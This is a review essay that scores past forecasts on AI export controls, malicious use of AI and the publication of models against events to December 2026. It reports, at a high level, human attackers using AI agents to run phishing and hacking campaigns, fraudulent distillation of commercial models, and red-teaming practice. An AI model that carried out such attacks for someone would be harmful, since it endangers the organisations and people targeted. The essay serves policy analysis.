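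The Act that entered into force in August 2024 has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Their developers must document how they trained a model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

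European lawmakers kept the system based on uses and added a second one based on the model itself, triggered by the amount of computing. This is close to what Aitel had asked for, a rule with a number in it. The number is crude, though, because computing power measures how much effort went into a model, not what it can do.

### The control on model weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with chips, put model weights under export control in January 2025. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. Anyone could still publish weights, and closed models weaker than the best open one were exempt.

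BIS had thus defined what Matheny thought impractical to define, at least for the largest models. It had also accepted CSET's other point, that there is no use in controlling what anybody can download. Under the exemption, for example, if a Chinese company published a model, the rule would stop covering every American model that the Chinese one surpassed.

A threshold based on computing also leaves out capable models trained with less of it, such as DeepSeek's V3. The final training run of V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. Even if the chips had worked at their top speed of roughly 2,000 trillion low-precision calculations a second the whole time, the total would have been about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold. The rule could not have applied to V3 in any case, because DeepSeek published the weights.

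The control on weights was never really tested, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would drop the rule. It objected mainly to the paperwork and to how the rule ranked friendly countries, so the decision is not evidence that officials had adopted CSET's view of software. That July the administration set up a programme to promote exports of American AI, including models, and its AI plan encouraged companies to publish weights.

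In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning both imports of AI technology from China and exports of it to China. That would have been closer to the sweeping control that people feared in 2018 than anything BIS has done.

### Copying a model through its answers

Most of the concern has since moved from stolen weights to distillation, which does not require the weights. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to answer the same way. Developers do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using the answers to build competing models.

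In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accused, and the number of exchanges does not show how much the copying improved anyone's model. A company still needs chips to train on the answers it collects.

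Proposed remedies include stricter identity checks on customers, sharing information about suspicious accounts between laboratories, and putting offending companies on the Entity List. All would be hard to enforce against a buyer who uses resellers and false names. The objections of 2019 would apply most strongly to a licence requirement for the answers themselves, because the controlled item would be ordinary text, produced billions of times a day for customers worldwide.

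Distillation supports Matheny's view that software controls are unlikely to stop software from spreading, though his reasons were theft and vague definitions. His expectation that controls would set the companies against the government now looks mistaken for private models. In 2019 Google, Facebook and OpenAI wrote to BIS about controls they might face, but by 2026 leading laboratories were asking the US government to help stop Chinese companies from copying their models.

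### Scores

The premise that AI systems do only narrow tasks no longer held by the end of 2024, and the agents of 2026 have made this clearer. The claim that companies want general-purpose software to be open held for libraries but not for the leading private models.

The forecasts that broad controls would do harm remain untested, because nobody imposed such controls. Matheny also expected that the democracies would probably keep their lead in AI, and American companies still made the strongest public models at both dates. That counts in his favour, but it is weak evidence that leaving software alone preserved the lead, because the chip controls of 2022 may have contributed.

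Uptake is scored "adopted" on both dates for both authors. Matheny's advice extended to weights, but his score excludes the four months of 2025 when a control on them existed on paper and no company had yet had to comply. The satellite-image rule fits the "rare cases" in which he accepted controls, though it was not one of his examples.

| Claim or advice | Part | End of 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
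| Each trained system serves a single narrow purpose (Flynn) | Premise | Failed | Failed |
| Companies want general-purpose AI software to spread (Flynn) | Premise | Partly held | Partly held |
| Existing rules cover the specialised software that needs control (Flynn) | Premise | Partly held | Partly held |
| AI software, including weights, is too hard to define for a control (Matheny) | Premise | Held | Partly held |
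| Broad software controls drive away talent and research (both) | Prediction | Untested | Untested |
| Software controls do not stop the software from spreading (both) | Prediction | Untested | Untested |
| Without broad software controls, the democracies keep their lead (Matheny) | Prediction | Borne out | Borne out |
| Add no new controls on general-purpose AI software (Flynn) | Uptake | Adopted | Adopted |
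| Keep export controls off AI software, with rare exceptions (Matheny) | Uptake | Adopted | Adopted |

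## Prepare for malicious use of AI (2018)

Flynn and Matheny thought controls would not stop AI software from spreading. Two years before his brief, Flynn was part of a larger group that started from much the same belief and asked how criminals, terrorists and repressive governments would use the software.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* began at a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk brought together specialists in AI, drones, computer security and counterterrorism. They spent the first day on possible attacks and defences. On the second, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures looked useful and practical. Brundage and colleagues published the paper a year later. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 26 authors from 14 institutions.

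The report covers only intentional harm, not accidents, biased algorithms or lost jobs. It sorts attacks into digital (on computers and networks), physical (on people and buildings) and political (such as propaganda and mass surveillance).

The paper's five-year horizon ended in February 2023. In the University of Cambridge's publicity for it, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh instead spoke of "the next five to ten years", which would run to February 2028.

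### The argument from cheap labour

Many attacks need skilled work, which limits how many people can carry them out. A phishing email tricks its reader into handing over a password or money. Spear phishing, which tailors the email to one victim, works better but takes longer. A criminal who needs two hours to research each victim can write to four people a day, or send a million identical messages that nearly everyone deletes. A program that does the research in seconds lets the criminal send tailored messages to far more people.

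Brundage and colleagues concluded that, without adequate defences, AI would change threats in three ways:

- Existing attacks would expand. More people could afford them, carry them out faster and aim at victims who had not been worth the trouble.
- New attacks would appear. Some would exceed human ability, such as copying a stranger's voice. Others would exploit flaws in the victim's own AI, such as a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it.
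- The typical attack would change. It would be more effective, more precisely aimed, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* reported no publicly documented AI-based attacks, only demonstrations by security researchers. It predicted that real attacks would come soon, and cited a survey in which 62 percent of attendees at a security conference expected AI attacks within a year.

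The report makes four high-level recommendations:

1. Policymakers should "collaborate closely with technical researchers" on investigating, preventing and mitigating malicious uses of AI.
2. AI researchers and engineers should "take the dual-use nature of their work seriously" (dual-use technology can serve both good and harmful ends). They should let the risk of misuse influence their research priorities and norms, and contact "relevant actors when harmful applications are foreseeable".
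3. The field should borrow best practices, where they suit AI, from research areas that have "more mature methods for addressing dual-use concerns". Computer security is the report's example.
4. The field should "actively seek to expand the range of stakeholders and domain experts" who discuss these problems.

It also lists topics for further research, including whether researchers should publish risky findings at all.

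The scenarios in the report are illustrations, and Brundage and colleagues warned that they were not "definitive forecasts". It is therefore fairer to ask how far each one has come than to count those that have not happened as failed predictions. An attack may be merely possible (the technology exists or somebody has demonstrated it), seen (there is a documented malicious case) or common (attackers use it routinely).

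### Phishing and hacking

The report described hypothetical software that would use a victim's online traces to write custom emails in "a writing style that mimics" the victim's friends and colleagues. Researchers at the security firm ZeroFox had already built a system that wrote tailored tweets and got many people to click.

By the end of 2024 attackers were using language models, but with modest results. Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, wrote that until January 2025 attackers had used Google's Gemini model mostly to work faster. TechTarget reported that Google had found Gemini gave them no new capabilities.

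The best-known number on AI phishing comes from Microsoft's 2025 security report. According to SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*, 54 percent of recipients clicked on AI-written phishing emails, against 12 percent for conventional ones. This does not show that AI deceives people better than a skilled criminal does, because conventional phishing is mostly mass-mailed, and it was already clear in 2018 that tailored messages did better. AI probably made tailoring cheaper, as the 2018 report had argued.

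In February 2026 Google said attackers were increasingly using language models to write "hyper-personalized, culturally nuanced lures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Google has published a list of ways AI is currently being used* (2026). That September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a Russian espionage group that had automated much of its phishing and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI-tailored phishing is probably common now, but this judgement is based on the trend these companies describe, not on a count of emails.

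Automated hacking took longer. In the report's scenario, eastern European gangs use AI software that finds flaws in other software to lock hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each to get their data back. The technology at the time was far from this. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA had held a contest for programs that attacked each other while defending themselves, and the winner did badly against human experts.

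At the end of 2024, nearly two years after the report's horizon passed, such hacking was still only a possibility, but it arrived within about a year. In November 2025 Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were using malware with AI built into it. The same month Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out attacks largely by itself. In May 2026 Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had made with AI. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker.) Criminals had planned to use it on a mass scale, but Google may have stopped them in time.

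In most of the hacking operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, AI either carried out the attack or coordinated it, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. AI agents did nearly all the work when a suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A political activist with stolen access keys attacked several victims in a campaign that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Chinese undergraduates ran another operation, according to CyberScoop (2026).

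Brundage and colleagues predicted this expansion, in which attacks that once took expert teams come within reach of amateurs. Their forecast that attacks would be harder to trace has also begun to come true, though for a different reason. They expected AI to let attackers act from a distance, but Anthropic's investigators found that they could no longer infer from an attack's quality who was behind it, since amateurs and intelligence services now work at a similar level.

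The report wrongly expected attackers to evade security software by exploiting advances in reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The breakthrough came instead from general-purpose language models that can write code. The scenario had millions of people locked out of their phones, but the victims in the recent cases are mostly organisations with data worth stealing.

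The evidence doesn't show that AI-run hacking is common. Anthropic picked its cases because they were notable and says they are not typical. Google describes "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers, but says they most often use it for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does. Microsoft's *AI is changing the physics of cybersecurity* (2026) says AI agents are "beginning to automate" more of an attack. All three companies sell AI or security services, so they have some reason to stress the danger, and Anthropic and Google see the use of their own models more clearly than the use of others.

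### Drones

In the physical domain, one scenario was that terrorists would use commercial drones or self-driving vehicles "to deliver explosives and cause crashes". Another was "one person launching an attack with many weaponized autonomous drones". The first was already partly real, because the Islamic State had attacked with cheap hobby drones. But people flew those drones, and the report was concerned with attacks in which software would fly them.

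Armies have moved far in this direction. Both sides in Ukraine fly small armed drones in huge numbers, and some can follow a target without a pilot. But the two scenarios involve terrorists and lone attackers, and there is little public evidence about those. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut down attempts to use its models for weapons software. The Russian group that Anthropic described also stole the software kit for a drone's vision system.

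AI companies are badly placed to notice this kind of misuse. They can monitor what customers ask their models to do, but a drone running freely available image-recognition software sends them no data. Both scenarios are therefore graded only as possible at both dates, and that grade is less certain than it would be for hacking.

### Faked media and the elections of 2024

The report raised the possibility of realistic videos of "state leaders seeming to make inflammatory comments they never actually made". Deepfakes, which put one person's face on another's body, had started to spread on Reddit in late 2017, mostly in pornography.

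By January 2024, with elections due in many countries, this was a mainstream fear. The World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the most severe short-term global risk and warned that AI was making it worse. The same month, voters received a phone call that faked President Biden's voice. A street magician in New Orleans had made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. PolitiFact notes that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

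The feared flood of election deepfakes did not come in 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined every use of AI in that year's elections that *WIRED* had collected worldwide, and estimated what each would have cost to make without AI. The security researcher Bruce Schneier quotes its main findings in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*: half the uses weren't deceptive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The Alan Turing Institute found only 27 pieces of AI-made content that went viral during the European elections. According to Vice's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* (2024), those mainly reached people who already agreed with them.

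Two of the biggest false stories of the American campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, did not depend on AI. But a researcher who spoke to PolitiFact thought deepfakes had stirred up hostility between the parties. That harm is real and hard to measure, but much smaller than a stolen election.

The argument that AI increases malicious use by reducing the labour required does not hold for political misinformation, where the effect was limited. Hacking was scarce partly because it needed rare skills, so AI that supplied those skills produced more hacking. False political stories were never scarce, and the Knight study concluded that demand for misinformation matters more than supply. If so, making it easier to produce changes little. Brundage and colleagues partly recognised this when they noted that propaganda does not need AI to be effective.

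"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also predicted that protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from attack. This now looks doubtful for politics, since AI has changed hacking far more than it has changed elections. The prediction looks more accurate for crime, because phishing is a form of manipulation and Microsoft (2026) still lists people as a heavily exploited way into a network.

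By the 2026 midterm campaign, deepfakes were common in American politics. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported that most state laws on deepfakes only require campaigns to disclose AI use. The prevalence of deepfakes doesn't show that they change election results, and they may do more damage to trust in genuine recordings. The 2018 report warned that convincing forgeries would make it easier for people to deny real evidence, and Microsoft says that synthetic content is eroding confidence in digital communications.

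The last scenario was propaganda tailored to individuals, with voters "targeted in swing districts with personalised messages". Companies have mostly caught cruder efforts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes accounts, apparently from China, that tried to generate anti-American content. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found attackers adding AI to their existing methods "rather than building new workflows around AI". Google tracked a pro-Russian campaign that seems to have cloned the voices of real journalists, but found no case in which AI had given propagandists a breakthrough. AI-made propaganda has been seen at both dates, but individually tailored propaganda remains only possible.

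| Scenario | February 2018 | End of 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored phishing by AI | Possible | Seen | Common |
| Automated hacking | Possible | Possible | Seen |
| Terrorists using self-guided drones or vehicles | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| One person attacking with many autonomous drones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Faked video or audio of political leaders | Possible | Seen | Common |
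| Propaganda tailored to individual voters | Possible | Possible | Possible |

### Who followed the advice

The third recommendation, to borrow from computer security, has had the clearest uptake. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of "red teaming", in which an organisation asks experts to attack its own systems to find flaws before real attackers do. Leading AI laboratories now do this routinely, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to test for dangerous abilities. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also publish misuse reports, a practice borrowed from security firms, which had long published such reports with code names for the attackers.

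Those reports are also evidence that some researchers take misuse seriously, as the second recommendation asked. OpenAI began publishing them in early 2024, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a permanent team that investigates misuse and bans the accounts involved. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse in the year to March 2026. But two of the 26 authors, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, helped found Anthropic, and both worked at OpenAI in 2018, so to some extent the authors were following their own recommendation. Uptake elsewhere is patchier. Anthropic notes that anyone can download hacking frameworks that reproduce much of what the 2025 state-sponsored campaign used.

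The best example of the first recommendation in practice is Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, whose technical staff test new models for the government. The United States announced a similar body that month. Britain also held an international summit at Bletchley Park that brought together governments, AI companies, academics and civil society groups, which closely matches the fourth recommendation.

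The 2018 report probably did not cause much of this. ChatGPT came out a year before the summit and did more to alarm governments than any report had.

### Advice too general to fail

The recommendation that "policymakers should collaborate closely with technical researchers" is hard to score because it doesn't specify how much collaboration is enough. It was also uncontroversial in 2018. Almost any conference could count as following it, and even a new government institute could count as falling short.

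The results can't show whether the advice was right either. If policymakers collaborate and attacks rise anyway, a defender of the advice can say they should have collaborated more. If attacks stay rare, the defender can say the collaboration worked. Khan and Flynn took a much bigger risk of being wrong when they named a type of machine, a size in nanometres and the share of capacity that China would lose. Some of Khan's later forecast did turn out wrong.

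Some of the report's predictions have the same weakness. Its prediction that attempts to misuse AI will increase as people use AI more, which it compares with the criminal use of electricity, could hardly have been wrong. It also predicts three changes to threats if adequate defences do not appear, but gives no measure of what is adequate. These changes do include a claim that could have failed, that AI would let more people carry out attacks that used to need experts. At the end of 2024, Google's evidence still suggested that AI mostly made existing attackers faster. The evidence from 2026 supports the claim, and the report deserves credit for it.

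*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that its recommendations are general. It says its main aim was to draw attention to problems, and that it sought to avoid "highly specific technical or policy proposals that may not be viable". It also acknowledges many disagreements among its 26 authors, and recommendations that so many people can all accept tend to be uncontroversial.

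The report could have recommended, more specifically, that from 2020 every laboratory releasing a powerful model first pay outsiders to attack it and publish the findings. Some of its 26 authors might have refused to sign, and critics could have complained about the cost. But anyone could have checked at the end of 2020 which laboratories had complied, and later whether their models were misused less.

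### Scores

The grades for the first and fourth recommendations mean little, because almost any activity would have earned them. The claim about public debate is graded "untested" because the report says only that AI "may" undermine it, and no election result could contradict that.

| Claim or advice | Part | End of 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software spreads easily to attackers | Premise | Held | Held |
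| AI lets more people carry out existing attacks, and faster | Prediction | Partly borne out | Borne out |
| AI makes new kinds of attack possible | Prediction | Partly borne out | Borne out |
| AI makes attacks harder to trace | Prediction | Untested | Partly borne out |
| AI may undermine truthful public debate | Prediction | Untested | Untested |
| Policymakers collaborate closely with technical researchers | Uptake | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |
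| AI researchers take dual use seriously | Uptake | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |
| Import best practices from fields such as computer security | Uptake | Partly adopted | Adopted |
| Bring more kinds of people into the discussion | Uptake | Adopted | Adopted |

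## Publish or withhold AI models (2016 to 2021)

Brundage and colleagues left others to research whether AI developers should go on publishing nearly everything they made, as most did in 2018. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu presented their work at conferences and often released the code, and OpenAI had the word "open" in its name. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, which gave both sides of the publication debate a real case to argue about.

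### Open now, closed later

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) considered near-term and long-term effects separately. In the near term, giving away existing code costs almost nothing and lets more people use it. The effect on new research is less clear, because a company that can't profit from an idea has less reason to fund the research behind it. Bostrom still guessed that a laboratory would speed up progress by choosing to publish more of its basic research, and that faster progress would do more good than harm.

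He worried most about the period just before somebody builds superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than people. Suppose a laboratory has one nearly working and needs six more months to install controls that keep it doing what its makers intend. If its rivals are two years behind, it can take the six months. But if they have all worked from the same published algorithms, several may be only weeks behind, and one of them may go ahead without the controls. The first laboratory then has to skip the safety work or risk losing its lead. It faces the same choice if the safe version of its system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

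Bostrom also saw long-term advantages in openness, because it would make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself and would let outsiders check whether a project was safe. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness, and that many people feared leaving control of advanced AI to a few. Bostrom concluded that developers should share safety methods and goals freely, but that openness about code and scientific results was harder to judge.

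He added that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. Governments can control computing power to some extent, so this is an early form of the reasoning behind the chip controls. He also considered a compromise in which a developer publishes freely while superintelligence is far off and stops when it gets close. But he pointed out that a promise to share reassures nobody if the developer can drop it at the critical moment.

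### Ways of publishing less

Brundage and colleagues treated openness as a scale, from describing a result vaguely to releasing the trained model with code and tutorials. The less a laboratory shares, the more skill and computing power an attacker needs to reproduce the result, but this also slows down honest researchers.

They suggested several options between publishing a model and withholding it. A laboratory could assess the risks of a result before publishing it, or share it only with vetted organisations. It could also offer "central access", in which customers use a model over the internet without receiving a copy. The provider can then ban harmful uses in its terms and limit how fast each customer uses the model, which makes mass phishing more expensive.

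Brundage and colleagues also listed weaknesses of central access. Customers might reconstruct the model from its answers, which is roughly what American laboratories later accused Chinese companies of doing. Central access concentrates power in a few companies, which some people at the 2017 workshop considered the biggest threat from AI. They also warned that developers should not use fear of misuse as an excuse for restricting access when their real motive was to stay ahead of competitors.

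#### Why AI is harder to patch than software

Much of the later debate borrowed from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first. The maker writes a fix, often within weeks, and the update reaches most users automatically. After that, publishing the flaw does little harm, and other programmers learn from it.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that AI researchers could not assume the same. In one case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no software update can fix. A closer comparison was a flaw in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. It let anyone with an ordinary key to a building work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key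 system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

Automatic detection of AI output was only a partial answer. A University of Washington team built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, to study how to detect them. When the team filtered Grover's articles with its detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect than unfiltered ones. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way.

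Shevlane and Dafoe also argued that a publication most helps people who can use the knowledge but could not have produced it. Who they are depends on what the laboratory releases. A new idea helps a skilled team that had not thought of it, code helps people with less skill, and weights help those who can't afford to train the model.

They rejected the common defence that somebody else would soon publish the same thing, arguing that a researcher should instead ask what rule the whole field ought to follow. They tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in "a significant fraction of cases". They did not weigh the other benefits of open science, which might still outweigh the harm.

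#### The Partnership on AI's advice

In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI made six recommendations intended to make this kind of thinking routine. The Partnership is a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society groups.

Two recommendations were that researchers report the likely consequences of their work and the computing power it used, and that they discuss such consequences openly with colleagues. Heads of research should review consequences early and praise staff who spot problems. Conferences and journals should check whether a paper seriously addresses its consequences, and send dangerous papers to a separate panel. The panel could suggest cutting some details or releasing the work in stages.

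The Partnership wanted a separate panel because judging a paper's consequences takes different expertise from judging its scientific merit. It also warned against deciding only on the risks authors listed, because authors who feared rejection might play them down. It admitted that its rules could become a box-ticking exercise, and that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company was withholding something for safety or to protect its intellectual property.

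### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it trained the model on 40 gigabytes of internet text. The company released a much smaller version and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Dario Amodei, Brundage and Clark signed both the announcement and the 2018 misuse report, so they were partly trying out their own ideas.

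| Date in 2019 | Adjustable numbers in the version released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. It planned to watch for misuse of each version and let selected partners study the larger ones before deciding what to do next.

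A day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academics who work on language as largely negative. Some said the model was nothing special, and others said OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention.

In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, tried to make OpenAI's delay pointless by publishing their own copy of the full GPT-2 model. They wanted to show how easily an attacker could do the same. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that computer security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI was taking many months. Salesforce released a larger language model that autumn. By November GPT-2 was no longer the largest model available, but OpenAI kept to its schedule so that others would have a complete example of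 a staged release.

OpenAI published a follow-up report in August and revised it in November. It had found no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the models' writing out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. So the full model, whose release had worried OpenAI most, wrote only slightly more convincing text than the version already released. Other partners showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda in their own style.

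The lack of misuse before November could mean that the delay worked, or that criminals had no interest in GPT-2. After November anyone could download the full model, and serious misuse still did not follow, so lack of interest is the better explanation.

### Clark and Brundage look back

Clark (2024), by then at Anthropic, revisited the decision five years later in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He thought that all the misuses OpenAI had listed had happened, but mostly with far better models released much later, and that they had done less damage than he expected. He thought the most disruptive use was one OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of low-grade web pages to earn money.

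Clark thought the team had got the timing wrong partly because it imagined attackers with skills and money much like its own. Few such attackers exist. Misuse grew when products like ChatGPT made the technology easy for ordinary people to use. He also regretted that OpenAI had tested only one of its fears, by comparing fake news articles with real ones.

He suspected that the slow release had even backfired by motivating other researchers to build copies and prove OpenAI wrong. Nobody can check what would have happened after an immediate release, but Gokaslan and Cohen's stated aim fits his theory.

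Clark's strongest argument is that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper as fast as AI does. He cited an estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and calculated that it would cost about $250 in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of a GPT-2-class model at only about $20, probably for the smallest version. But the argument is about keeping one particular model out of reach. A government that wants to slow access to the newest models needs only those models to stay expensive, and they have stayed expensive.

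Clark's lesson was to push a few policies that would be good in any future and avoid plans designed for one imagined future. He had turned against government licences for AI developers and against making large open models harder to release, because he thought governments never give up a power once they have it. Anthropic would have needed such a licence, so he had an interest in the question. The history of chip policy is evidence against his view of governments, since the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule four months after BIS issued it.

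He still backed one recommendation from the GPT-2 announcement, that governments should monitor how AI spreads and measure what it can do. This advice did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous.

The dispute over this history resumed in March 2025, when OpenAI published an account of its approach to safety. OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to its former belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden jump. If that were true, a company could practise for the jump only by treating weak models as if they were dangerous.

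Brundage, who had left OpenAI a few months earlier, accused the company of rewriting history. He replied that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, the same policy it now called "iterative deployment" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said that none of this had assumed a sudden jump. He worried that the new account would lead OpenAI to keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of immediate danger.

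The documents from 2019 support Brundage about the motive. Spam, fake news and impersonation don't require a sudden jump in ability, and Clark recalls that the team expected bigger models of the same kind to be better. OpenAI's argument that its caution was excessive is stronger, because Clark, who helped make the decision, largely agrees.

### Paid access, a leak and open Chinese models

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 under the central access arrangement that Brundage and colleagues had described. The company said the income would pay for research and that it could cut off anyone who misused the model. It had set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that July.

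Google and Anthropic also keep the weights of their strongest models private. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or the computing power used to train it, citing both competition and safety. As the Partnership on AI had predicted, outsiders could not tell how much each reason counted.

Meta tried something between publishing and withholding. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion adjustable numbers, called weights, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted them online. Sharing with vetted people, another of the 2018 ideas, failed here because a single careless or disloyal recipient can leak the weights to everyone. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use, including most businesses.

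The US government then had to decide whether to restrict such releases. President Biden had ordered a study in October 2023, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published its report in July 2024. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect evidence, test models and be ready to act if the risks grew. No later US rule, including the Diffusion Rule, has restricted the publication of weights.

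That month Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* that the conflict among experts between the "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps was also receding. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts had broadly agreed by January 2025 to judge open release by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or existing technology.

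Shevlane and Dafoe had argued against something close to this standard. If every developer compares its model with those already published, each release adds only a little risk, even when ten releases together add a lot. Marginal risk is a practical test, though, because a developer can measure the difference between two models but can't decide for the whole field. No other body has made decisions for the whole field either. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), developers in early 2026 still had no common standards for when to release an advanced model openly, and their safety practices differed greatly between companies and countries.

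Chinese companies became the main publishers of strong open-weight models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Alibaba and Moonshot AI released more that year. In August 2025 OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed American models by some months. A House report in November treated American companies' use of the Chinese models as a security risk.

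### Who saw this coming

None of the papers predicted outright that laboratories would close their models to make money, but two contain parts of that prediction. Bostrom explained why companies profit from keeping ideas to themselves and described a developer that starts open and closes later, though he expected it to close for safety reasons. Brundage and colleagues saw that a company might claim safety reasons for a commercial decision. The Partnership on AI made the same point in 2021, when GPT-3 had already been on sale for months.

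Nobody predicted that companies in a rival state would publish the strongest open models. Bostrom listed Baidu among the firms that published their research, though, and his account of why firms publish fits the Chinese companies well. He noted that a laboratory that lets researchers publish can hire better people, because ambitious researchers want recognition. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave much the same reason in 2024. Bostrom also noted that a firm may give away one product to sell another.

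The chip controls probably added a reason to release model weights, one that was hard to foresee in 2016. A company with too few chips can't serve many customers itself. If it gives away the weights, its users supply the chips, and the company still gains influence and a reputation.

The papers mostly discussed what should be published by laboratories their authors could hope to persuade. Brundage and colleagues did ask whether people without access to a central provider's model would be too far behind to build their own. When others are some months behind, an American company that withholds a model delays attackers' access to a similar one by about that long. That delay is useful against hacking, because defenders can use the better model to find and fix flaws first. It is much less useful against voice fraud, for the reason Shevlane and Dafoe gave.

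### Scores

Bostrom's forecast of a tighter race is about the last stage before superintelligence, so it remains untested, and the evidence so far is mixed. Open models have helped followers stay close to the leaders, but the leading American companies are also close to one another, and they keep their weights private. His claim about computing power has held up better. Chinese developers with good algorithms complain mainly about chips, though private research still gives the leaders part of their advantage.

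Shevlane and Dafoe's premise that AI misuse is hard to patch against held up well at the end of 2024. OpenAI, for example, released a tool for detecting AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it six months later because it was too inaccurate. By December 2026, much of the worst misuse was hacking, where defenders can fix the flaws, so the premise describes only part of the problem. Their claim about "a significant fraction of cases" is too vague to be proved wrong.

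OpenAI's forecast of misuse gets half credit because the misuse came much later than OpenAI expected. Central access also gets half credit. Providers have found and banned many abusers, but some used the services for crime before they were caught. Staged release survives mainly in another form, with companies often giving a new closed model to testers or selected customers before everyone else. The NeurIPS conference began asking authors about the effects of their work in 2020, before the Partnership gave its advice, and has kept doing so. The largest laboratories, however, stopped reporting their computing power.

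| Claim or advice | Part | End of 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses AI exploits are harder to fix than software flaws (Shevlane and Dafoe) | Premise | Held | Partly held |
| Openness spreads existing techniques faster (Bostrom) | Prediction | Borne out | Borne out |
| If algorithms are shared, computing power separates developers (Bostrom) | Prediction | Partly borne out | Partly borne out |
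| Openness tightens the final race to superintelligence (Bostrom) | Prediction | Untested | Untested |
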